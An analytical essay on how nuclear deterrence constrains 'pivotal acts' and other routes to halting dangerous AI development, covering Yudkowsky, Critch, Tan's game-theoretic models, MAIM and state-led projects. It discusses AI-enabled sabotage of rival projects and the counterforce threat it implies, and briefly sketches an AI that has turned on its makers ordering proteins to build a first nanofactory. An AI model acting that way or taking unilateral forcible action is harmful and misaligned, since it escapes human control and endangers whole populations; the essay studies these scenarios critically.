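# Nuclear deterrence as pressure toward state-led or multilateral AI restraint

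## Nuclear deterrence, pivotal acts and capability margins

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. It took shape in the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each built an arsenal large enough to ruin the other, and in recent years it has entered the debate on advanced artificial intelligence. Some people who expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) fear that a badly made one could end human control of the future. A few of them have concluded that whoever first builds a very capable and obedient AI should use it to stop every other dangerous project. But the United States and China, which host the leading projects, both have nuclear weapons, so an attempt to disable their AI programs could start a nuclear war. That risk affects who, if anyone, could stop these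 projects.

### How a deterrent threat works

Much of the vocabulary comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966). *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020) explains his scheme for military readers. Deterrence, in Schelling's sense, is a threat to answer an act with unacceptable harm, so that the adversary never begins it. Compellence, a word he coined, is a threat meant to make an adversary do something, including stop or undo what it has already started, and the punishment usually continues until the adversary complies. In both cases the target decides whether to give in. Schelling contrasted them with brute force, in which the stronger side takes or destroys what it wants regardless of what the target chooses.

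Compellence is much harder than deterrence. A deterred state can say it never meant to attack, and nobody can prove otherwise, whereas a compelled state has to back down in public. The demand needs a deadline, or the target has no reason to act, but too short a deadline makes compliance impossible. The target must also know how much will satisfy the coercer and believe that the punishment will stop once it complies. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 per cent of the time.

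The distinction also applies to AI. A government that warns a rival not to begin building superintelligence is practising deterrence. Once the project is running, demanding that the rival stop is compellence, and the rival has more to lose by complying because it has already spent money and committed national prestige. An attacker who wrecks the data centres is using brute force.

A threat of retaliation deters only if the means of retaliation can survive the attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958) used this point to argue against the common belief that a few bombs on each side were enough. The journalist Richard Rovere had imagined ten thousand Soviet missiles facing ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers, and thought that aggression would still be folly. Wohlstetter put the chance of one of those bombers surviving, even in a dispersed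 and heavily sheltered force, at about one in a million. He argued that a retaliatory force must do six things: operate stably and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate its defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. An attacker who could reliably block any one of these could prevent retaliation.

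*Second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an enemy's first attack. US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara's "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967) made it a planning standard. He required a force that could take a surprise attack and still inflict "unacceptable damage", and he added that a potential aggressor had to believe both in the force and in the will to use it. American alert forces then carried more than 2,200 weapons. By his figures, 400 of them delivered on the Soviet Union would have destroyed over a third of its population and half of its industry. When both sides have such a force, each can destroy the other even after being struck first, a condition called mutual assured destruction (MAD). The way out of MAD is a successful counterforce strike, an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they can fire.

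Deterrence can also break down earlier, while one side is still gaining strength. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, whereas a pre-emptive attack aims to forestall an assault that seems imminent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that states fearing a rival's decisive advantage have resorted to preventive war before. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the idea to AI, arguing that a government that expected the United States to use AI to threaten its survival might risk nuclear escalation to prevent this. It might do so even if no AI could deliver such power, because it would be acting on what it believed. Any attempt to dominate through AI therefore creates nuclear danger both beforehand, when rivals might attack the leader preventively, and afterwards,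 when those whose projects the leader has shut down might retaliate.

### What makes an act pivotal

Stopping all the other projects at once is called a pivotal act. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, introduced the term and was strict about its meaning. His definition, as quoted in the post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, covers "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The post reports discussion of the term in 2020. The term spread faster after MIRI released a set of conversations in 2021, and the post suggests that most people probably learned it from context and never read the definition.

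The strange time-scale is meant to exclude work that is merely helpful and very damaging actions that only delay the problem. Yudkowsky has applied the test to bombing every chip factory on earth, which he would not call pivotal. A generation later the factories would be back, or better algorithms would have made the surviving chips sufficient, and the world would face the same problem again. Tiny machines that melted every large cluster of AI chips and kept anyone from assembling another would pass, since development would stay suspended until somebody chose to let it resume. Yudkowsky offers this as an illustration and regards it as unrealistic, partly because making such machines safe to release would itself be an enormous technical problem.

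His definition includes some acts that don't stop anyone from building AI. For example, an AI could copy human researchers into computers and run them thousands of times faster than life, giving them centuries in which to learn how to build AI safely. The term is now ordinarily used more narrowly: a single action, usually taken with advanced AI, that lastingly prevents anyone from building a catastrophically dangerous AI. Nuclear weapons are an obstacle to acts of this narrower kind. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who opposes the idea, describes a plan in which a team with a safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people) would "forcibly (even if nonviolently) shut down all other AGI projects".

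To shut down every rival AI project, the team has to act in the countries where those projects are. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Both countries are among the nine nuclear-armed states listed in SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). More than four-fifths of the hardware is therefore in two nuclear powers, and an act that spared either of them would leave the danger in place. If an American laboratory closed down its American competitors, that would be a matter for the police and the courts, but closing down the Chinese ones would be a foreign attack on a state with around 620 warheads and an arsenal that SIPRI estimates is growing faster than any other.

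This problem is worse because the effect has to last. A single night of sabotage would give a government a reason to retaliate, but the sabotage itself would be brief. Permanently preventing a country from assembling a large cluster of chips means controlling part of its industry, and its government would have a reason to resist for as long as that control lasted. The actor could close the laboratories by brute force alone, but the government in Beijing or Washington could still decide to use its missiles, so the actor would also have to deter it, disarm it or win its consent.

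### Capability margin and political legitimacy

An actor's *capability margin* is how far its AI-enabled abilities exceed those of everyone who might resist or retaliate. People who write about AI often speak of a "lead", but they use the word for three different gaps, and an actor can have one without the others.

The most familiar capability margin is a lead over other laboratories. A company whose models are several months ahead of its competitors' may still have no means of stopping a missile, yet foreign governments may treat its lead as a national one. Patell and Guest give the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that played the board game Go at a superhuman level. According to a study they quote, Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A laboratory can therefore attract the same suspicion as a superpower without having a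 superpower's forces to protect it.

A lead over rival states' AI, by contrast, depends on a whole country's chips, electricity, talent and models, and on how much of these its government can use. Epoch AI's figures suggest that the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. That is a large advantage in a race to superintelligence, but it has no direct effect on China's nuclear warheads.

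A pivotal act against an unwilling nuclear power requires the ability to prevent retaliation. Patell and Guest make this a condition of any *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. The leader has to bring the expected harm from a retaliatory attack below "unacceptably disastrous levels", and they think it is far from clear that anyone could. An attacker who destroyed 99 per cent of China's 620 or so warheads would still leave about six. Those six would have to clear the rest of Wohlstetter's hurdles, but the attacker could lose cities if any of them did.

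*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to AGI as a game, contains a compact way of writing this down. Let π be the probability that a first strike neutralises the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D the damage if the strike fails, I the up-front cost of the attempt and V the value of success. The attacker breaks even when

πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, or V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

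If we ignore I and the strike has a 90 per cent chance of working (π = 0.9), the prize has to be worth only a ninth of the damage from retaliation. At 50 per cent it has to equal the damage, and at 1 per cent it has to be worth 99 times as much. A secure second-strike force keeps π close to zero, so hardly any prize is large enough.

When the paper turns from the nuclear standoff to AI, it assumes that whoever reaches AGI first, provided the AGI is aligned with its owner, will dominate the other side "across all domains", leaving the loser without a credible second strike. This assumption puts π in the formula at or near one. But it is disputed whether a lead over a rival's AI would bring the power to disarm that rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry that AI could help an attacker find submarines and missiles. The political scientist James Fearon,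 whom Rendall and colleagues cite on the other side, argues that countermeasures could frustrate even a superintelligence.

An actor needs political legitimacy as well as strength. *Political legitimacy* is the legal authority, consent and accountability that lead others to accept an action and not resist it. It affects the margin directly, because an actor has to outmatch only those who might resist. But legitimacy in one place does not carry over to another. A vote in Congress could make an operation against foreign data centres lawful in the United States without making it more acceptable in Beijing. Where nuclear retaliation is the worry, the consent of the state able to retaliate matters most.

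### Four routes

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes keeping dangerous AI out of the world through many acts by many people and institutions, rather than a single pivotal act. This requires more coordination but may call for less extreme risk-taking. The main proposals can be sorted by who acts and with whose permission.

One laboratory, acting alone, could build the first sufficiently capable AI and use it to shut down the rest. A state or an allied coalition could instead take the lead, backed by public authority and armed forces. Rival states could also deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* likens it to mutual assured destruction (MAD). Finally, governments could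 agree to stop short of superintelligence, with each party able to verify that the others are complying.

Few authors make the full argument from nuclear risk to a choice among these four routes. Rendall and colleagues argue that because the leading AI powers are nuclear-armed and a race between them could end in war, the United States should put safety first, both on its own and in cooperation with others. Patell and Guest also fear preventive war but conclude more narrowly that Washington should consider binding itself not to threaten other states' survival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to threaten sabotage in any case and want to build a stable regime from those threats. These proposals differ despite their overlapping premises, and it remains an open question which route would still work once a target can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

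## One laboratory acting alone, and the objection from nuclear retaliation

A pivotal act by a single laboratory needs the least help from governments of the four routes, because it requires no law or treaty. The best-known case for such an act is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He has since called for governments to shut down development worldwide, but anyone who prefers another route still has to answer his 2022 argument.

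### Why Yudkowsky thought somebody would have to act

Yudkowsky begins from the claim that a lead in AI does not last. Powerful chips are widespread and researchers keep publishing better methods, so he expects that two years after one actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be too. He had described the sequence more fully in the *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a chat with invited guests in September 2021. In that scenario, DeepMind would get to AGI first. If China or France did not steal the code at once, somebody else would have their own version in another year. After two years, the technology would start to reach Facebook's researchers, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies copying it from one another. Even if the first few builders were all careful, one careless successor would be enough to destroy the world.

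Yudkowsky argues that careful developers cannot protect everyone by building only weak, harmless systems, because these would not stop another laboratory from building a dangerous one. For example, using GPT-4 to post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter might improve public debate, but it would not stop Facebook from building an AI that destroys the world six months later. He adds that nobody has found an act weak enough to be safe but strong enough to stop every other project, and that if one existed, people could probably carry it out now without waiting for AI. Critch quotes this passage in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* and agrees with it.

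That leaves governments, and Yudkowsky had little hope for them. In the 2021 chat he said that even a handful of major governments could not prevent the next project unless they were "willing to start nuclear wars over things". He expected officials to turn public fear of AI into a reason for building it first, and he thought a government project would be much more hopeless than DeepMind. In mentioning nuclear war, he already conceded part of the objection from retaliation. Stopping a foreign project by ordinary means could lead to nuclear war, and most governments would rather let the project run. A pivotal act is attractive because an AI might stop the project by means that no government has.

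So while only one or a few actors have AGI, one of them must use it to stop the rest. The strength of this argument depends on how bad the alternative would be, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be about as bad as possible. He writes that he would accept an AGI able to carry out a pivotal task if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at a few percent has no reason to accept that risk.

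His usual example was to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processing units that developers use to train most large models, though he never planned to do this. He called it a mild overestimate of the power that a real act would need, and he liked it partly because he could truthfully tell an indignant listener that he did not advocate it. He said he had an easier act in mind, but he did not name it and thought politicians would not discuss it either. The nuclear objection is hard to test against an unnamed act, because the act might cross no border that a nuclear state cares about, or it might alarm such a state more than losing its chips would.

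### Who would protect the laboratory

A reader asked Yudkowsky whether he expected a major government, or a coalition of governments, to be backing the team if its machines worked and melted the chips. Otherwise, the reader thought, the nearest authority would arrest the team, confiscate the AI and force them to use it for other goals. Yudkowsky had no confident answer. He could not see the owners of the big laboratories, or their local governments, knowingly going along with a pivotal act. The best he could picture was Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, making an emergency pact with Singapore, and he found even that much easier to imagine than aligning the AI.

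The reader doubted that Singapore would be enough. A small government would come under heavy legal and diplomatic pressure after helping to destroy other people's property, and many larger governments would be tempted to seize the AI and the team. Yudkowsky's defense against such pressure was the machines themselves. If they can search the whole earth for GPU farms and melt them without hurting anyone, it is probably not much harder to have them melt other things, or to demonstrate convincingly that they could. That ability would make Singapore a less inviting target.

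This is a good answer to the worry about seizure, but it makes the nuclear problem worse. A device that destroys only AI chips is a tool of sabotage, whereas the team's protection depends on one that can find and melt arbitrary objects, including missiles, submarines and radars. That would look like a counterforce weapon, and every nuclear-armed government would have to plan on the assumption that the team might use it as one.

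The protection may also come too late. One critic with an engineering background argued that coming up with the design had been less than 1 per cent of the work in every system he had built. He said nanomachines would need new factories, which would need new machinery, which would need components that took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive even before the chip shortage of the early 2020s. During that time, technicians would talk about the work and competitors would wonder what the building was for. He added that a threat works only if the people making it are safe from a pre-emptive strike, and that a company might face a police search or, depending on the country, a missile attack.

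Yudkowsky would reject the premise about factories. In his example of a fast route, an AI that has turned on its makers emails a DNA sequence to a firm that makes proteins to order, and the proteins are mixed in a beaker to form a first tiny factory. If something like that is possible, a government might have very little time to notice and intervene. If the critic is right, it has months or years, and a foreign government that learns of the plan during that time has a motive and an opportunity to attack preventively. Deterrence theory can't settle this disagreement, because it is about engineering.

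### Critch's objections and the answers to them

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it with great care, and that if the first group builds a safe AGI while other projects continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe one. But he denies that the first group must therefore stop the others itself. He argues that well before a company has AGI, it will have developed other surprising abilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

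Much of Critch's case concerns the harm the plan does before anyone carries it out. A laboratory that means to sabotage its competitors has to hire people willing to do it. Such people will get on badly with other institutions and, as the staff grows, with one another. He thinks the chief executive would have reason to worry too, since an employee who will break into a rival's systems for the greater good might leave with a copy of the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company. Word will get out as staff change jobs. Competitors will then fear for their property and perhaps their physical safety, and each will rush to carry out its own version of the plan first. Once the team has the technology, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before the others can shut it down or defend themselves.

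David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contains a formal version of the worry about racing. Take two developers, each of whom believes that its own AI is more likely to be safe than the other's. Write s for the probability of safety and D for the damage that an unsafe AI would do to everybody. By launching first, a developer gains not only the prize but also, in its own estimation, a reduction in the risk of catastrophe worth

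D(s_own − s_rival),

which Tan calls the saviour premium. If D is 100, and a developer puts its own chance of safety at 90 per cent and its rival's at 80 per cent, the premium is 10. With a launch cost of 1, that developer would go ahead even if the AI were commercially worthless. The rival may hold the mirror image of the same belief, and they cannot both be right. The premium also grows with D, so those who fear catastrophe most have the strongest incentive to hurry. Tan is modelling the launch of an AGI and not an attack on other people's, but a team that plans a pivotal act because it trusts nobody else is in the same position.

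Critch also objects to AI laboratories appointing themselves to destroy hardware. He thinks humanity should develop electromagnetic pulse devices that could destroy it in an emergency, and the emergencies he lists include an irresponsible nation building AGI unsafely. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he sketches an alternative, an "AI immune system" that would combine a far more secure internet with a network of pulse emitters to shut down any infrastructure that appeared to be running rogue AI. Several states and companies would each design or install a part in their own jurisdictions. He argues that such a "pivotal process" would be safer because the world would not change all at once, and easier because nobody would alarm others with a plan to change it.

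Yudkowsky replied in a comment on the essay that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer. He asked what violence would be used against countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers, and who would control the weapons. He said he had written "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary these things are. Another commenter pointed out that an emitter able to reach a distant computer is in effect a missile, and asked what would happen if the system were in the United States and the rogue AI seemed to be in China or Russia. The commenter thought that firing into another country "could be awkward" if that country had not already agreed.

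This is as near as the exchange comes to nuclear war. Critch mentions the violation of state boundaries, and he thinks a distributed process would make the dynamics between laboratories and militaries safer, but he does not argue from nuclear retaliation. His objections would be just as strong in a world without nuclear weapons. His own preferred scheme would also face the nuclear objection wherever a nuclear-armed state declined to take part, because that state could still launch its missiles even if the enforcers had better credentials.

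A defender of pivotal acts answered him on different grounds, arguing that a project that refuses to attempt one is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but that the overall risk doesn't fall, because another project may cause the disaster instead. The defender added that extra steps and consultations slow down only the teams willing to consult. The defender also objected to making the subject taboo, because if humanity did turn out to need a pivotal act, a team that had never been able to discuss one openly would have to improvise.

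Critch's hope of winning over outsiders also depends on how people react to a frightening demonstration, and Tan's model gives some reason for pessimism. A limited AI disaster, often called a "warning shot", raises everyone's estimate of D. But the leader and the follower suffer D alike, so a higher estimate does not make leading less attractive relative to following. For a developer that thinks itself the safest, it makes leading more attractive. In this model, the warning helps only if governments respond by changing what the winner stands to gain or lose. Critch wants outsiders to do roughly that, so the model does not refute him.

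His objections seem strongest against a laboratory that keeps such a plan for years, recruits for it and lets competitors find out. They are weaker against a team that discovers late that it has the only safe system and that no government will act. For that team, the possibility of nuclear retaliation is the more serious obstacle.

### The nuclear objection

The objection from nuclear retaliation has four premises, each open to dispute. First, an act that lastingly stops every dangerous project has to stop projects inside nuclear-armed states. Second, a government there may mistake the act for an attack on its nuclear forces or its survival. Third, the laboratory has no means of deterring that government from retaliating. Fourth, the government will blame the state where the laboratory is located, whether or not that state knew about the act. If all four are true, a private team would be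 risking its host country's cities on its own judgement, without asking the people who live in them.

**Reaching into nuclear states.** Destroying or disabling AI hardware would be hard to do without reaching into the United States and China, but other acts might avoid this. One participant in these debates has argued that an aligned AI could outgrow any later rival by building up industry, claiming unused resources in space and developing defences against weapons such as engineered diseases. A dangerous newcomer would then have no chance against it, even with equal technology. This would violate no state's sovereignty, though other governments might complain under the Outer Space Treaty. Another suggestion is to run fast copies of human thinkers, who would watch the world's AI projects and intervene locally, with much less destruction, before anything dangerous happened.

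The suggestion about growth is the more interesting of the two because it would replace an attack with a defence, but it is doubtful how much it helps with retaliation. A private company that was visibly on its way to outgrowing every country would frighten governments long before it finished, and they might strike while they still could. The fast copies would still have to intervene somewhere, and an unauthorised raid on a Chinese data centre is an attack on Chinese soil even if it is carried out neatly. It seems that most pivotal acts would involve intervening inside nuclear states, and that the rest would still threaten them.

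**How a target would read the act.** The objection is most open to dispute on this point, because nuclear retaliation for non-lethal sabotage is not automatic. A government that has lost data centres but no people, missiles or warning radars would have to weigh a nuclear strike against the near-certainty of a nuclear reply. Mutual assured destruction therefore restrains the victim of sabotage as much as the saboteur. The victim could instead expel diplomats, seize assets, attack computer networks, or fire a conventional missile at the laboratory. Nuclear-armed states have suffered serious attacks before without using their nuclear weapons.

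But this reassurance assumes that the government can tell what is happening to it. If machines of unknown origin are melting processors across the country, its leaders cannot easily check whether the missile submarines are next. They know the machines could attack them, because the team relies on everyone knowing this to protect itself from seizure. A government that believes it is about to lose its ability to retaliate has a reason to use its weapons at once, and it may have only minutes to decide. Yudkowsky's version would also prevent anybody from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. This ban would cover the armed forces as well as technology companies, and a general staff might regard it as the beginning of disarmament.

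The team could try to reduce the danger by sparing military sites, announcing its purpose as it acted, and leaving early-warning systems conspicuously untouched. These precautions would probably lower the chance of war, but only if the target believed the announcement, which would come from strangers who had just carried out the largest act of sabotage in history.

A laboratory has no warheads, but Yudkowsky's reply about melting other objects amounts to saying that it would have an equally good deterrent. A deterrent works only on people who know about it beforehand. If the laboratory keeps its abilities secret until the act, they deter nobody while governments are deciding how to respond. If it demonstrates them earlier, it warns those governments and gives them a reason to raid it. After the act, the laboratory has to use threats to make states give up, indefinitely, something they already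 had. This is compellence, which is hard even for governments with armies.

A laboratory in a nuclear-armed country has some protection, because anyone who fires a nuclear missile at it must expect the country to fire back. But that protection depends on the country's weapons, and the country has not agreed to use them on the laboratory's behalf. A laboratory in Singapore, which has no nuclear weapons, would not have this protection.

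If the laboratory were American, Beijing might well assume that Washington had ordered the act, given how Chinese military researchers reportedly saw AlphaGo. Washington could reasonably reply, over whatever channel still worked, that no American government would choose to destroy AI hardware everywhere, because the United States would lose far more of it than China. It could also arrest the team to support this claim.

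The arrest might make matters worse, though. Once all the other projects are gone, the team's AI is the only powerful one left, and it is on American soil. If the American authorities take custody of it, as the reader who questioned Yudkowsky expected, they will effectively have a monopoly on the technology everyone was racing for. Beijing would then have to believe both that Washington had not planned this and that Washington would not use the AI. Even if Washington had not planned it, Chinese planners could not count on Washington leaving the AI unused.

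These points leave the objection weaker than its bluntest version but still serious. A pivotal act might not lead to nuclear war, but whether it did would depend on the fears of several governments over which the laboratory has no influence.

### How good the odds would have to be

The number of governments matters a great deal. An act that reached the whole world would give all nine nuclear-armed states a grievance. Suppose the team's AI could prevent any one of them from retaliating with 95 per cent reliability, and suppose that success against one state was independent of success against the others. The chance of neutralising all nine would be

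0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63,

which leaves a 37 per cent chance that at least one gets through. To reach 99 per cent overall, the AI would need to be about 99.9 per cent reliable against each state.

Independence is a strong assumption, and here it lowers the overall figure. One AI using one method would tend to succeed against every arsenal or fail against every arsenal, and if the outcomes were perfectly correlated, the overall figure would be 95 per cent again. But the nine arsenals differ in how their owners hide them, move them and pass on the order to fire, so the overall figure is probably between 63 and 95 per cent.

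The calculation also assumes that every government able to retaliate would do so. If each had only a one in ten chance of retaliating, the chance of avoiding retaliation would rise to about 96 per cent. But a team that could not prevent retaliation at all, and relied entirely on restraint, would have only a 39 per cent chance of avoiding it, even if each of the nine governments had a 90 per cent chance of holding back. The ban also has to last. Even if the overall risk of retaliation were only 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through thirty years without it would be about 74 per cent.

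Whether odds like these are acceptable depends on what the team thinks it is buying. Tan's break-even threshold for a nuclear first strike can help here:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

He does not apply it to pivotal acts, but it can be adapted by reading π as the chance that the act succeeds and nobody retaliates, with D still the damage if it fails and I the cost of trying. With I = 1 and D = 100, V* is about 102 when π is 0.5, 12.2 when π is 0.9 and 2.0 when π is 0.99. With nine states and 95 per cent reliability against each, π is 0.63 and V* is about 60. Raising π from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the necessary prize by a factor of six, so a team with any doubts about its shield would do well to spend its effort on making it more reliable.

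The adaptation also makes it plain why people like Yudkowsky might be unmoved by the whole objection. For them the prize is the survival of humanity. Let p be the probability of extinction if nobody acts, and X the harm that extinction would do. If a failed act brings retaliation and leaves the danger from AI where it was, success is worth V = pX, and the act breaks even when

π = (I + D) / (pX + D).

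If extinction would be ten times as bad as the retaliation (X = 1,000), someone who puts p at 90 per cent should go ahead with only a 10 per cent chance of success, while someone who puts p at 5 per cent should wait until the chance is 67 per cent. The two might agree completely about missiles, submarines and the temperament of China's leaders and still give opposite advice, because they disagree about AI.

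This does not fully answer the objection. The people who would die in the retaliation have their own estimates of p, and most of them have never heard of the laboratory. The government deciding whether to fire also has an estimate, and if it thinks the danger from AI is small, it will see the team's action as an attack rather than a rescue. Critch's question about who has the right to act therefore applies here too, with more at stake than the property of rival companies. Tan connects his saviour premium with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues called the "unilateralist's curse". When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the most confident actor tends to take it, and that actor may well be mistaken.

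Tan himself uses the first-strike formula to contrast nuclear deterrence with a race to AGI, where he concludes that deterrence fails. In a nuclear standoff, a side that waits survives, so the damage from a failed strike counts fully against striking. In his model of the AGI race, waiting gives no safety, because an unsafe AI ruins both sides no matter who launched it. If the winner takes everything, the leader expects sV − (1 − s)D − I and the follower expects −(1 − s)D, where s is again the chance that the AI is safe. The damage term is the same in both expressions, so it cancels when a developer compares leading with following, and the developer launches once the prize V exceeds I/s. With I = 1, D = 100 and s = 0.5, that threshold is 2, although the leader's expected payoff is negative until the prize reaches 102. Tan calls the range between those two figures the "suicide region".

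If Tan is right that an aligned AGI would cancel the loser's second strike, a laboratory that got there first might have little to fear from foreign missiles. But the follower in his model can only wait or rush out an unsafe AI of its own in self-defence. It cannot bomb the leader's data centres, or threaten to, before the leader launches its AGI. A nuclear-armed government can do both, and on Tan's assumptions it has strong reason to, because it expects to lose everything by waiting. Deterrence may fail in his model partly because he gives the follower nothing to threaten the leader with.

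He proposes two remedies that also bear on the laboratory's position. A developer would post a large sum before launch and forfeit it if it deployed an AI without independent safety certification, and the winner would share the prize. With the numbers above, the follower's share would have to be about 49.5 per cent before developers stopped launching too early. A pivotal act does the opposite of sharing the prize, since it leaves every rival with no advanced AI. The team could promise to share the benefits with the countries whose projects it had closed, which might make retaliation less likely. But the Chinese government would have little reason to rely on that promise if the US government was not a party to it and could seize the AI the next day.

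## A state or an allied coalition taking the lead

A government can make Beijing a promise that a laboratory cannot, and can back it with force. A nuclear-armed state has a deterrent, so anyone planning to bomb its data centres must expect retaliation. It also has legal authority to use force, unlike a company. Its intelligence services can protect the project from theft and find out how far rivals have got. It can use embassies, hotlines and summit meetings to warn those rivals, or to try to convince them that an operation already under way is not the start of a nuclear attack.

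State leadership would largely remove two problems that a private team could not solve. The state can deter retaliation, and nobody has to work out whether the host government was involved. But a pivotal act would still have to interfere with AI projects inside other nuclear-armed countries, and their governments might find it more frightening coming from Washington than from a company. Chinese leaders could only guess whether a company could find their missiles, but they know that the United States has spent decades planning how to find them and has weapons to destroy them. The best argument for state leadership is probably that a state could use its lead to deter and bargain, without a surprise attack on everyone else's projects.

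Security is another argument for a state-led or allied project, since a lead that a rival can copy doesn't last. The Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a year-long investigation of what a national effort would involve. The investigation also concluded that setting up and securing a national project would not be easy either.

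### A national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". In the chapter *IV. The Project* he predicts that the American security establishment will suddenly recognise what is at stake and take charge, and that the leading laboratories will merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). The reading notes *AGI as National Security* explain that he had in mind something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed, not literal nationalisation. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach picks out the demands of his that bear most on deterrence, which are that the laboratories be as secure as the B-21 bomber programme and that nuclear deterrence cover strikes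 on American data centres.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, issued 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, MeriTalk reported. Commissioner Jacob Helberg defended this by saying that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

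The commission defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every cognitive domain. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, which weakens the comparison with the atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state might benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, whether or not that state was the first to build it. Rivals would then have time to keep up.

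In a national project, the president would control the AI through the Pentagon or a similar body, and company staff would do most of the work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven safety features for a project under direct US government control. Such a project threatens rivals with permanent military inferiority, and the commission's recommendation offered them nothing in return. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once the United States was clearly going to win. China would give up the race, and the United States would share the peaceful benefits and leave China's internal affairs alone.

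Two years later, companies still build the leading American models and the Pentagon buys them under contract. Soon after the commission made its proposal, Katzke and Futerman noted that it had had little influence on US military or industrial policy, which aimed at a general technological lead over China. Aschenbrenner, who has since started an investment fund named after his essay, expected the state to absorb the laboratories by 2027 or 2028, and that date has not yet passed.

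The prediction that a state will take over AI development may be wrong. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* compares AI with electricity, which every tank and missile factory needs, though no government ever ran a Manhattan Project for it. Armed forces usually buy general-purpose technologies as customers, because nationalising them is expensive and unnecessary. This is a good reason to doubt that the state will take over AI that merely makes everything work better. The argument is weaker for a system that could disarm a superpower, because no government would willingly leave such a system under a supplier's control.

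### An alliance of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a broader version, which he called an "entente", in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for advanced chips, deny adversaries access to it, and use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". It would also share the benefits of AI with a growing circle of countries in return for their support, until even its adversaries did better by joining than by competing. He hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the democracies' position when the Soviet Union collapsed.

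Under this approach, companies would keep building the AI while allied governments controlled the chips and the military uses. Rivals would choose between a share of the benefits, on the coalition's terms, and isolation against a stronger enemy. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) likewise urged the United States to work with allies to secure a democratic advantage in frontier AI. Eric Schmidt, one of its co-authors, helped propose MAIM a few months later.

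An alliance gains legitimacy among its members, who were never likely to attack it. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* makes a sharper criticism, that a coalition that bases its authority on democratic legitimacy weakens its claim to that authority when it writes rules that exclude others. Max Tegmark argued in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy was fundamentally flawed even by the standard of American national security.

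Amodei has changed his position considerably, but gradually. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic still called for democracies to lead and for authoritarian countries not to gain military dominance through AI. In early 2026, Amodei added a condition in *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to The Decoder, he wanted democracies to use AI only in ways that would not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. That May, Anthropic again urged the United States not to squander its large lead in computing power.

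The biggest change came in September, when Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI developers must slow down so that safety work can keep up. He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic has committed to doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", despite the difficulty of verifying compliance.

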